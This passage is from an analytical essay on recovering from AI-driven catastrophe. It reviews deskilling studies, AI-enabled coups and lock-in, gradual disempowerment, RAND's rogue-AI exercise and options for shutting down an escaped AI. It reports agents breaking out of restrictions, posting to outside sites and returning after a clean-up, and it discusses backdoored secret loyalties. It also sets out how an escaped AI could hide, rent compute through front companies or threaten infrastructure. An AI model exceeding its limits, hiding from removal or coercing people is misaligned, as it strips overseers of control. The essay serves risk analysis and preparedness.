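If people have come to rely on a system, recovery requires both switching it off and having people who can do the work without it. The most discussed evidence on whether they can comes from Polish hospitals. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors spot adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with those still done without AI in the three months after it.

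| Examinations | Number | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Perhaps they had got used to waiting for the software to point something out.

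The study was observational, however, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a specialist in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Trials have generally found that AI helps doctors find more adenomas, but here the rate with AI (bottom row of the table) was lower than the earlier unaided rate. A different mix of patients or a heavier workload would explain that more easily than lost skill would, although both may have played a part. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations.

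A bigger gap for crisis planning is that the researchers did not take the AI away and follow the doctors to see if their detection rate recovered. The Polish figures therefore don't show whether the lost skill would come back after a fortnight of practice, which would make the loss a nuisance, or take years of training to rebuild, which would be a real obstacle to recovery.

Other studies suggest that the loss depends on what people hand over. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and took away the usual automation. The pilots still handled the controls fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a computer display. A manual drill that checks only whether staff remember the physical routine could miss this kind of loss.

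People who have never learned the job are in a worse position. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish school pupils different kinds of help with maths practice. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group in practice, then 17% worse in an exam without it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided the harm. An organisation that wants to keep a human fallback would benefit from checking how its trainees use AI, since its experienced staff will eventually retire. None of these studies is large or long enough to show whether a whole society could lose its fallback in this way.

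### Small incidents with working responders

In every organisation involved in these incidents, people still followed the orders of those in charge. OpenAI could turn off its own machines, Hugging Face could rebuild its servers and Australian ministers could order a review. Nobody depended on the agents for an essential service, so stopping them took time and money but put no patients at risk. The incidents therefore provide decent evidence about tracing an incident to its source and cleaning up afterwards, but almost none about recovering from an entrenched system or actor.

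The agents also sought only test answers and data for their assigned tasks, and some of OpenAI's agents refused to join in when they saw what the others were doing. Eleven days of internet access would have been more dangerous if the agents had been trying to evade human control.

Laboratory results do not translate directly to real incidents. When a behaviour survives retraining in an experiment, it has survived only that remedy, because the researchers chose not to use others. Real responders can also delete the model or go back to an older version, which removes the behaviour. In the shutdown experiments, too, the researchers kept control of the power supply. But a deployed model, unlike a laboratory one, can have customers who object to its removal or copies on computers the developer does not control, and these might keep an ordinary fault in circulation long after a fix exists.

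The published cases also give no reliable rate of recovery, because incidents can go unreported. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's agents wrote to outside websites. Researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, and reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Small incidents that ended well may go unreported too, as small, successful bank rescues do.

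## Arguments about how AI could make an outcome permanent

Nobody has yet lived through an irreversible outcome from AI, so the case that one could happen rests on argument. Most writers who make that case look at what has ended bad outcomes in the past, such as a dictator's death or a general strike, and argue that advanced AI could eliminate these remedies. They may be wrong about which remedies AI could eliminate, or overlook others that people would still have.

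### Rulers who no longer need followers

A small group that wants to seize a country normally needs thousands of people to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but the troops never stormed the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed on the third day. Rulers who succeed still depend on soldiers, tax collectors and engineers, and many autocracies ended when such people stopped obeying.

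Suppose a plot needs 50 commanders, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing to take part or exposing it. The chance that none of them refuses or exposes it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If the plot needs only five commanders, the chance is 77%. Real commanders watch each other and tend to obey or refuse together, so the true figures would differ, but plotters are still safer if they need fewer people.

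Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI more capable than humans could let a tiny group, or even one person, stage a coup in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen:

- Political or military leaders replace people with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- Someone at an AI company gives its systems a secret loyalty. Military robots might pass every security test and then take part in a coup after the army has deployed them.
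- A few officials or executives keep for themselves an AI that is superhuman at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking, and use it to build up their power until they can stage a coup.

The sleeper-agent experiments lend some support to the idea of a secret loyalty, because the hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. But writing insecure code when a particular year appears is far easier for a model than recognising the right moment for a coup and staying loyal through years of updates. *Here Are The Pathways*, a forum post that presents the threat as convincing, says there is "little empirical work" on it.

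AI systems might also refuse, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, and developers could train a military model to reject illegal orders. But copies of one model would probably all make the same decision. A country that automates its army replaces thousands of separate decisions with one, and whoever trains the model can change that decision. This is why Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and want developers to audit their models for secret loyalties and share access to the strongest ones.

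The handover looks like the weakest step. An army has to automate so much of its work that human refusal no longer matters, while the people who would lose their veto can still use it. They may let it happen, since each purchase can pass for ordinary modernisation. But the plotter also has to trust the AI. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that a plotter could not easily use people to keep the AI in check during the coup, which would make it very easy for a misaligned system (one with goals its owner did not intend) to take power for itself. An attempt to entrench one person could therefore end in a loss of human control.

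### How a regime could stop its goals from changing

A successful coup does not last forever by itself, because dictators die and their successors quarrel. The best-known argument that AI could change this is *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do almost any intellectual work at least as well as people can. The philosopher William MacAskill retells the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), using the example of a dominant world power that wants its constitution to last:

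1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means of enforcement, for instance by building all military and police robots to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from making robots that do not.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. As the working copies learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have their old goals.

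Crisis planners would recognise the stored weights as a known-good state. Here a regime uses it to undo reforms as well as damage.

Copying works extremely well for data. Suppose the regime keeps three copies of a file, and a given bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks. A majority vote among the copies gives the wrong value only if at least two have flipped, and the chance of that is about three in a trillion. This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, which Maersk's 150 linked servers did not.

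An AGI's behaviour can also change even if its weights are copied perfectly. The sleeper agents behaved differently once their cue appeared, though their weights had not changed. A regime could not easily rule out such a cue in its own AGI, and reloading the original weights would not remove the fault.

Even a sound AGI might not make a regime and its goals permanent. MacAskill compares the reloaded original to the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, whom a court could ask what they meant by the US Constitution. The ghosts would have to rule on things that did not exist when they were alive. The regime may make fatal mistakes in a changed world if they stick to the letter of the text, but its goals can drift if they may reinterpret it. An AGI would probably handle this better than human courts do, but nobody has shown that it could do so for a thousand years.

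Forethought's essay covers several other forces that have kept history moving, and for each it describes a technology or situation that could stop it.

| What has changed regimes | How advanced technology might prevent it | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers age and die | Drugs against ageing, uploaded minds or AI imitations of the ruler | None of these exists in a form that could govern |
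| Each generation has its own values | Designers choose the preferences of AI workers, and perhaps of children | The designers may disagree or make mistakes |
| Leaders blunder | AI forecasts and plans for them | Their opponents may have AI as well |
| Inventions upset the balance of power | Society eventually discovers nearly everything it can | Nobody knows how far away that point is |
| Other countries interfere | One power dominates, or defence becomes far easier than attack | Earlier defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, did not last |

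MacAskill illustrates the first row by imagining that Stalin trained an AI imitation of himself in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Such a regime might never give way to an outsider's idea of justice, but it might not be stable internally. Stalin had many of his colleagues shot in the 1930s, and the copies might turn on each other in the same way, so an AI designed to be loyal would protect the regime better than one designed to resemble its dictator.

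MacAskill prefers the term "path dependence" to "lock-in". Path dependence means that early events shape what can happen later. One reason for his preference is that a ruler may be able to change a society but never want to, so nothing is literally locked. This distinction matters little to the people under that ruler, since only the ruler can make the change.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, meaning the uncertainty over how well things eventually go, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal judgement, and it assumes that AGI is reasonably likely to arrive soon and to bring explosive technological progress. Holden Karnofsky made lock-in part of a widely read case that this century is the most important in history, but acknowledged that the argument for it was weak. In Cold Takes' *Weak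 point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky called an earlier discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it relied on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*.

### An economy and a state that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could make an outcome permanent without anyone planning it. It argues that large institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but that the institutions' less visible dependence on people to function may matter more. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and workers have received about 60% of its income for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, skilled workers and willing soldiers, which has given them a reason to build schools and extend rights.

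AI could weaken this dependence through a series of individually sensible decisions. A company adopts AI because its competitors have, and finds that close human oversight makes it slower than they are. Young people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, so the skills begin to disappear before the automation arrives. As wages shrink, the government collects more of its revenue from AI companies and less from workers. The companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Elections continue, but officials rely on AI to draft, interpret and carry out the laws, and voters' wishes have less and less effect on the result.

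Something similar could happen to culture. Harmful ideologies have tended to limit their own spread, because a movement that ruins its followers' lives eventually has too few of them left to sustain it. If AI systems write, recommend and repeat most of the content that circulates, an idea could keep spreading however much it harms the people who believe it.

People have usually corrected institutions through strikes, boycotts, taxes, elections and, as a last resort, revolt. All of these work partly because the institution needs the people involved. Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy state to rein in a bad economy, or the reverse, can just move the problem elsewhere. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. That would protect people from poverty, but citizens would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended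 on them for revenue.

People might stay rich and lose only their influence, or AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities.

The nearest real precedent is the "rentier state", which gets its income from oil or a similar source and can ignore its taxpayers. The analogy is fair, but Norway, whose democracy was well established before it found oil, suggests that existing institutions may matter more than the source of income. Economic data have given the theory little support so far. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan discussed the American evidence in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026, in a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation.

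The step from "less needed" to "unable to reverse it" is the most doubtful one, and Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, challenges it in *Why do we need social singularity?* Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that makes them better, and that they show society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. But people respond to what they think is happening to them, as depositors do when they empty a sound bank because of a rumour, and they may organise against AI long before it has made them powerless. Jedlička calls a sudden social break that people bring about because they expect a technological one a "social singularity".

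*Gradual Disempowerment* partly explains why opposition might fail. Countries and companies that hold back on AI may lose out to those that don't, and a government with AI surveillance could predict and prevent protests. These arguments don't justify leaving opposition out of the account, and Jedlička is probably right that disempowerment would not proceed smoothly.

Conflict does not guarantee recovery either. Jedlička's social mechanisms include lock-in and people's attachment to AI, which was strong enough in 2025 to bring GPT-4o back. The effect of a backlash would depend heavily on its timing. As long as hospitals and tax offices can still work without AI, angry voters could force a government to remove it. Twenty years later, the same anger might lead a frightened government to use its AI-run police, which would entrench the government along with the AI system.

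### Why no single day would look like an emergency

Crisis teams meet in response to an event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2025 classification of AI dangers, treats gradual loss of control as a process with no single agent behind it and no single defining event. A crisis team would therefore have no attacker to identify and no machine to unplug. The paper places most of the remedies downstream, in how society absorbs AI and meets people's basic needs.

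The usual warning signs would also be missing. Kulveit and colleagues think early disempowerment could coincide with strong growth, less crime and more efficient public services. In their simplified model, which draws on simulations by other researchers, wages rise early in the transition and then collapse before automation is complete, so an official watching wages would see no sign of trouble at first.

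Suppose the share of a country's essential work that people could do without AI falls by 5% a year. The share would halve in about 14 years, though no annual drop would be larger than the one before. A crisis office told to respond to a 10% drop within a year would never act. Meanwhile, switching the AI systems off would do more and more harm, so the shutdown rule from the theory section would increasingly favour waiting, and officials could defend every decision they made.

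Governments could create an alarm by choosing in advance what to measure and what limit to set. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests measuring AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. These measures are hard to interpret because there is no outside standard for how well an economy serves people. Also, a company whose directors approve every AI recommendation could truthfully report that humans make all its decisions.

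Some versions of the gradual story end in a sudden crisis. In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's 2025 account, as Jedlička describes it, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and lost rights wear society down until it collapses. Responders would then face an obvious emergency, but they might mistake the trigger for the cause. Fishery managers in Lake Michigan could have made the same mistake by blaming the sea lamprey and overlooking decades of overfishing.

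### An AI that people cannot switch off

A permanent loss of control could also begin with one AI system that escapes. It would need goals its developers did not intend and the ability to plan for the long term. It would then have to copy itself onto computers its developers don't control, obtain money and hardware, survive attempts to remove it, and eventually operate without human help. People have normally dealt with runaway software by deleting it, fixing the vulnerability it exploited, or cutting off its power and network connection.

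There is evidence for the early stages. OpenAI's agents broke out of their restrictions in 2026 and found a way back after the first clean-up. There is also evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain tasks with little or no human help. Google reported in May 2026 that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised Google for withholding the code and logs, but agreed that the experiment added to this evidence. However, none of the incidents described earlier involved an AI that copied its own weights elsewhere, paid for its own computers and survived a determined search.

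Hardware limits what an escaped AI could do. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fits on a single server with eight large chips. That server draws around 10 kilowatts, about as much as eight American homes, and would be very hard to find among the millions of machines in the world's data centres. A hundred thousand chips would draw more than 100 megawatts, which no grid operator could overlook. So an escaped AI can easily stay hidden while it is small, but hiding gets harder as it grows, unless it spreads the work over many accounts that look like ordinary customers' accounts.

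Chips also wear out. If a tenth of them fail each year and nobody replaces them, half are gone in under seven years and 99% within 44. An AI that cannot replace its chips has not made its escape permanent, because people could outlast it if they can keep themselves safe in the meantime. Replacing the chips without human help would be extremely difficult. The most advanced chips come from a handful of factories, which use lithography machines that only one company, in the Netherlands, can make. An independent AI would need mines, power stations, chip factories and robots that could repair other robots.

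It is tempting to conclude that people will keep the upper hand until AI has all of these things. But people have leverage only if they can withhold what the AI needs and are willing to do so, and they could lose it much earlier:

- The suppliers may not know who their customer is. An AI with stolen or earned money could rent computers through a front company.
- Cutting the supply may hurt people. The same data centre might also run hospitals and payment networks.
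- Someone may gain from continuing. A government that thinks the AI is helping it against a rival could offer it shelter.
- The AI may be able to retaliate, for instance by threatening to shut down an electricity grid.

Coups are hard to carry out because they fail if any essential helper refuses, but the AI needs only one possible helper to agree. If 50 companies or governments could each supply the AI, and each has a 95% chance of refusing, the chance that they all refuse is only about 8%. However, a small helper may not be enough for a large AI, and governments can punish companies that help it.

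The hardest period for the AI would be between escape and independence, when it still needs people and they know it exists. Whether it could get through probably depends as much on how divided people are as on its own abilities.

### Which steps have evidence behind them

| Step | Nearest evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| A model keeps a secret loyalty through safety training | Experiments with much simpler hidden behaviour | Partial evidence |
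| AI replaces enough soldiers and officials to make refusal harmless | None on the scale required | Conjecture |
| Copies preserve an AGI's weights exactly | Ordinary error correction | Well established |
| The AGI keeps the same goals for centuries | Current models have faults that training does not reliably remove | Conjecture |
| Competition pushes organisations to hand over decisions | Familiar commercial and military incentives | Plausible, extent unknown |
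| States that need their citizens less also serve them less | Oil states, with exceptions | Historical analogy |
| Citizens can no longer reverse the change | None | Conjecture, and disputed |
| Agents break out of their limits and return after a clean-up | OpenAI's incident in July 2026 | Observed |
| An escaped AI survives a determined international search | None | Conjecture |
| AI makes its own chips and power without people | None | Conjecture |

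There is less evidence for the later steps in each chain, which are the ones that would make an outcome permanent. This is partly unavoidable, because anyone who observed the last step could do little about it.

People sometimes estimate the probability of such a chain by giving each step a probability and multiplying, so five steps at 50% each give about 3%. This can be too low, because if one step happens, AI is probably very capable and people badly organised, which makes the next step more likely too. The chance of a permanent result is also higher than the chance of any one chain, since several different chains end in one. But people can also overestimate a chain's probability, because adding details can make a story more persuasive even though each detail is one more thing that might not happen.

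### If AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the most influential general objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They distinguish between AI methods, the applications that companies build with them, and people's adoption of those applications, which proceed at different speeds. Even if the methods improve quickly, they expect the effects on the economy and society to take decades, because organisations have to redesign their work and satisfy regulators. They expect people and organisations to stay in control throughout, with controlling AI making up a growing share of human work. They dismiss "superintelligent" AI as "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

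This argument is mainly about how long people take to adopt AI, so rapid progress in what AI can do does not refute it. If the argument is correct, armies will automate slowly enough for legislators and officers to see the danger, and the explosive progress MacAskill describes will not occur.

Kapoor and Narayanan narrowed the argument in their 2026 reply to Thompson, pointing out that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Slow adoption should therefore restrain a general who wants an army of loyal robots much more than a small group that uses a secret model to break into other people's systems. In the second case, the outcome depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

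They want governments to invest in resilience, by which they mean many defences spread across society, and they think attempts to keep dangerous AI from most people would be brittle. Limits on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and they expect adversaries to match the leading models within months.

This would also undermine a coup that relies on exclusive access to a powerful model, since nobody would have exclusive access for long. But a lead of a few months might be enough, depending on how fast AI improves. If AI capability, by some measure, doubles every year, a developer with a six-month lead is ahead by a factor of about 1.4. If it doubles every month, the factor is 64. Much of the disagreement between MacAskill and the normal-technology view is about which of these rates is closer to the truth, and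 whether a developer could turn such a lead into physical power before rivals catch up.

Kapoor and Narayanan call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not responsible for that harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedure. Such powers could themselves help to entrench a government. Their alternative, resilience, works only for shocks that leave somebody able to repair the defences. Spreading the defences widely makes this more likely, but it does not help if everybody's defences depend on the same AI model.

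The objection is least reassuring about entrenched systems, because decades are long enough for people to become dependent on them. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan foresees chief executives who can leave most or all of a company's major decisions to AI. Narayanan thinks humans would still be in control because the executive could say no. In the view of Kulveit and colleagues, an executive who never says no is well on the way to losing that ability.

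Other sceptics doubt that institutions are so fragile. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) mock forecasts that AGI will dissolve every human institution it touches, like the alchemists' universal solvent. Courts, markets and bureaucracies tend to survive new technology and adapt it to their own purposes. This is a good argument against predictions of sudden collapse, but an institution that resists change does not necessarily serve the public, and an entrenched system would resist change too.

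### Rival powers

Foreign enemies have ended many regimes that their own people could not remove. A ruler with advanced AI would still face such enemies unless one country came to dominate all the others. MacAskill considers this fairly likely after an intelligence explosion, because even a small lead could then become decisive.

Rivals might act before that happened. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* examines a proposed regime of "Mutually Assured AI Malfunction", in which states would deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. The post calls the idea interesting but dependent on several assumptions. A government would have to detect the rival project in time, know which data centres to attack, and convince the rival that it would do so without starting a wider war. If the decisive advance came from better software on existing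 computers, outsiders might see little sign of it.

A lasting balance of power could still make outcomes permanent. If defence became much easier than attack, each regime could be permanent within its own borders. Other regimes might give its people somewhere to flee, but would not otherwise help them. MacAskill also imagines two powers signing a treaty that AGIs on both sides enforce indefinitely. Such a treaty could prevent a war, but it could equally make a bad settlement permanent.

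Rivalry between powers is a decent safeguard against a single world ruler but a poor one against losing control to AI, and in some respects it makes the other two outcomes more likely. A country that keeps humans in charge of its army and administration may fall behind one that does not, so competition encourages the dependence on AI that creates an entrenched system. Competition also gives each side a motive to shelter an escaped AI that seems useful.

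### From decades to forever

Most of the evidence about entrenchment concerns decades, whereas *AGI and Lock-in* is about far longer periods. MacAskill connects these timescales with the idea of "lock-in escape velocity". A world government that is fairly sure of staying in power for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure the following 40. It would never need a technology that guarantees permanent rule, and the last chance to stop it could come long before such a technology exists.

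A regime's chance of surviving depends on how fast its risk of losing power falls. The table shows this chance under three assumptions about how fast the risk falls. Each period lasts twice as long as the one before.

| Risk of falling | Chance of lasting 1,270 years (7 periods) | Chance of lasting 1.3 million years (17 periods) | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% in every year | about 3 in a million | practically zero | zero |
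| 10% in every period | 48% | 17% | zero |
| 10% in the first period, then half as much in each later one | 81% | 81% | 81% |

Even the middle row requires a large drop in the regime's risk, from about 1% a year in the first decade to below 0.02% a year by the seventh period, which lasts 640 years. The bottom row requires the yearly risk to keep falling indefinitely, by three quarters each time the period doubles. A single danger that the regime cannot reduce, such as a flaw in the AGI that guards it or a rival it has not discovered, would eventually bring it down.

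AI-supported regimes that last for centuries are much more plausible than ones that last forever. MacAskill notes that the US Constitution has preserved some of its framers' values for nearly 250 years without AI, but those values survived in modified form, through a civil war and 27 amendments. That history does not show what would happen under a regime that could prevent amendments and civil wars.

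Whether such a regime would last for centuries or forever affects what is worth protecting now, though the difference may matter little to people living under it. If the regime might fall in 80 years, then hidden archives, exiles who remember how elections work and factories that can run without AI could all be useful. If it can never fall, they are useless, and every effort should go into preventing the regime. Since nobody can tell the two cases apart in advance, there is a good argument for keeping the archives anyway, as long as people do not use them to justify risking such a regime.

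## Crisis exercises and studies of emergency shutdown

Nobody has yet seen a government respond to an AI that has escaped onto the world's computers, but researchers can give officials an invented crisis and record what they decide. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has done this for other threats for decades. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a method called "The Day After", which RAND used to study nuclear proliferation and then, in the 1990s, attacks on computer networks. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now uses the method for AI and has run hundreds of simulations.

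### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise about AI agents that nobody controls. RAND ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Participants played members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each run took two hours and had two turns.

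When the first turn begins, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power control systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and there are reports of similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems around the world and have begun to take over factories. They have no known motive and do not communicate.

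Fifty people took part: seven current or former senior officials, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in the fourth run came from government, compared with only one of the 12 in the third.

In the first turn, the players' choices depended on whom they blamed. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in an international coalition, and if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against a country and cooperate closely with it in the same week, so a wrong guess could start a conflict with a state whose help the responders need.

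The players therefore looked for steps that would help no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Hugging Face did something similar on a small scale in July 2026, when it repaired its network before it knew whose model had broken in.

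Players in all four runs wanted to switch off infected machines and disconnect vulnerable infrastructure, but doubted that the United States could do this on a large scale. They did not know which machines were most at risk. Without a better guide, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which is too broad for an operator to use in deciding what to unplug. A targeted shutdown would also need help from manufacturers, including foreign ones, because many of the robots may be imported. Some players wanted physical off switches built into the machines, since a compromised machine might not respond to a command sent over the network. Players in two runs worried about how these switches would affect security and civil rights.

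By the second turn, the players also wanted backup systems for services like finance, food and health care, a private channel to Beijing, and ways to counterattack. Many wished somebody had written a detailed plan before the crisis. Two groups argued about whether civilians should help, and neither reached agreement. Some players thought the public might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others pointed out that vigilantes could wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

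### What the players could not test

Many players thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible by the second turn. The agents were already in so many systems that players expected much critical infrastructure to be compromised, perhaps too badly to recover easily. One group said the agents had probably got into the telephone and data networks too, so the government might have to organise a shutdown over lines the agents controlled.

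The exercise recorded the opinions of well-informed people about a situation that RAND invented. RAND wrote both turns in advance, so no decision in the first turn could stop the agents from spreading in the second. The exercise therefore gives no evidence of how likely such an AI is, or of how much a faster response would improve the chance of containment, the figure the shutdown calculation most depends on. Running it hundreds more times would not answer either question. Girven, a RAND researcher, describes the aim of the series as "not prediction but preparedness".

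An exercise of this kind is much better at exposing gaps and disagreements. If a former senior official asks which machines to switch off first and nobody in the room knows, that is a real gap in decision-makers' knowledge, however improbable the scenario. The argument about vigilantes is also useful to have before a crisis. But two hours of discussion cannot show whether engineers could build the capabilities that players asked for, or whether those capabilities would work. Smith and colleagues suggest future runs in which players already have fast attribution or better-protected infrastructure, which would at least show whether these capabilities change what people decide.

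The recoverability assumption also went largely untested, because play stopped a week into the crisis. RAND gave the players authority at the start, and they kept it throughout. The players asked for backups but did not have to check whether the backups were clean, choose which hospitals to reconnect first, or deal with a second outbreak from a missed machine. OpenAI's real clean-up in July 2026 failed at this later stage, after the server was running again and staff had restarted the agents.

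### Three ways to stop an AI everywhere at once

The players' ideas for a counterattack included electromagnetic pulse weapons. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines that idea and two others, shutting down the internet and releasing specialised AI. Vermeer, who also co-wrote the report on the Robot Insurgency exercise, chose measures that might work worldwide and that the United States could conceivably take alone and at short notice. The study considers only an AI that poses a catastrophic threat and can keep running without human maintenance.

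One way to try to destroy the hardware an AI runs on is to explode a nuclear weapon at high altitude, producing an electromagnetic pulse that creates a sudden voltage in anything that conducts electricity. At the pulse's peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a conductor one centimetre long picks up 500 volts, which may be enough to ruin small components. However, a windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold, reducing the voltage in the same conductor to about 50, and large data centres may have such shielding. Longer wires collect more energy, so the pulse could well black out a city and leave the AI's servers intact. Vermeer thinks nobody can know the real effect without setting off such a weapon.

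Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. The explosions would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable, and that cutting the power to a data centre or a region would be better if responders knew where the AI was.

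Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to copy itself and for its copies to coordinate. The main obstacle is that the internet has no central switch. Vermeer considers three substitutes:

- Routing. Networks constantly tell each other which addresses they can reach. If the largest providers all withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and Washington would need control of nearly all of them at the same moment.
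- Names. The domain name system turns names like those of websites into numeric addresses. Twelve organisations run its root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, so this is the easier target. But many other computers keep copies of the records, and most lookups would go on working for about a day. An AI could also use the numeric addresses directly.
- Cables and exchanges. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and the main groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private links and more than a thousand smaller exchanges would remain.

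People would lose a great deal in any of these cases, because banks, emergency services, traffic control and industrial plants all use the internet.

Specialised AI would do less damage if it worked. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. They would need advanced hacking abilities and would have to keep modifying themselves to evade the rogue AI's countermeasures. A "hunter/killer AI" would break into infected computers and delete the rogue AI. It could use whole data centres, whereas the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But the hunter might need as much independence as its target to win, and people could then lose control of the hunter too. Vermeer rates these tools as more likely to work than the other measures, but they are highly speculative.

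Vermeer's study is preliminary work by one researcher, without experiments, and it gives a better idea of the harm these measures would cause than of how well they would work. Several of its objections depend on how capable the AI is. An AI assumed to be capable enough can get round any measure, but a less capable one might rely on domain names as people do. The study also leaves out local measures, such as cutting a data centre's power or isolating part of a network, so it does not show that every kind of shutdown would fail.

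### Containment that is hard to undo

Most of these measures would not eliminate the AI. Vermeer notes that an internet shutdown would contain a rogue AI without eradicating it, and that people would have to organise the eradication without the internet. Even an electromagnetic pulse would remove only the copies on machines it destroys.

Suppose the AI has copies on a million computers. The government shuts down the internet, and responders find and delete 90% of the remaining copies each week. After six weeks, one copy would be left on average. If that copy doubled every day once the internet came back, there would be a million copies again in 20 days. Responders would need to keep the internet off until they were confident they had found every copy, while the shutdown did more damage each week. New Zealand faced the same difficulty with its border, but most people there could still go to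 work and buy food.

The measures also differ in how easily people could reverse them. The last column of this table is a judgement based on how each measure works.

| Measure | Would it remove the AI? | What people would have to do to reverse the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing internet routes | No | Announce the routes again |
| Stopping the root servers | No | Restart them and check their records |
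| Cutting cables and exchanges | No | Repair the equipment, some of it under the sea |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Only from machines that it destroys | Replace electronics and damaged parts of the power grid |
| Digital vermin | No | Remove them from every computer they have reached |
| Hunter/killer AI | Yes, if it works | Switch it off, if it still obeys |

Withdrawn routes are easy to restore, but a capable AI might find other routes. Physical damage to the network is harder for the AI to get around, but also harder to repair. A pulse would create much the same problem for people as for the AI. Maersk could rebuild its network quickly because it still had electricity and an airline to carry the surviving copy of its directory. A government that had destroyed its own power grid would find it far harder to restore anything, however good its backups. The AI might also have protected backups,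 and Vermeer warns that crippling the computers and communications people need to fight it would then be counterproductive.

Vermeer accepts that recovery might have to come second to stopping the rogue AI. A built-in off switch for the digital vermin would be optional, partly because the AI could find it and use it. Putting recovery second is defensible if the alternative is a permanent loss of control, since a poor and damaged society that can still make its own decisions is better placed than one that cannot. But it makes sense only if the measure works, and Vermeer doubts that any of these would. A government's response might do it lasting damage without preventing the loss of control.

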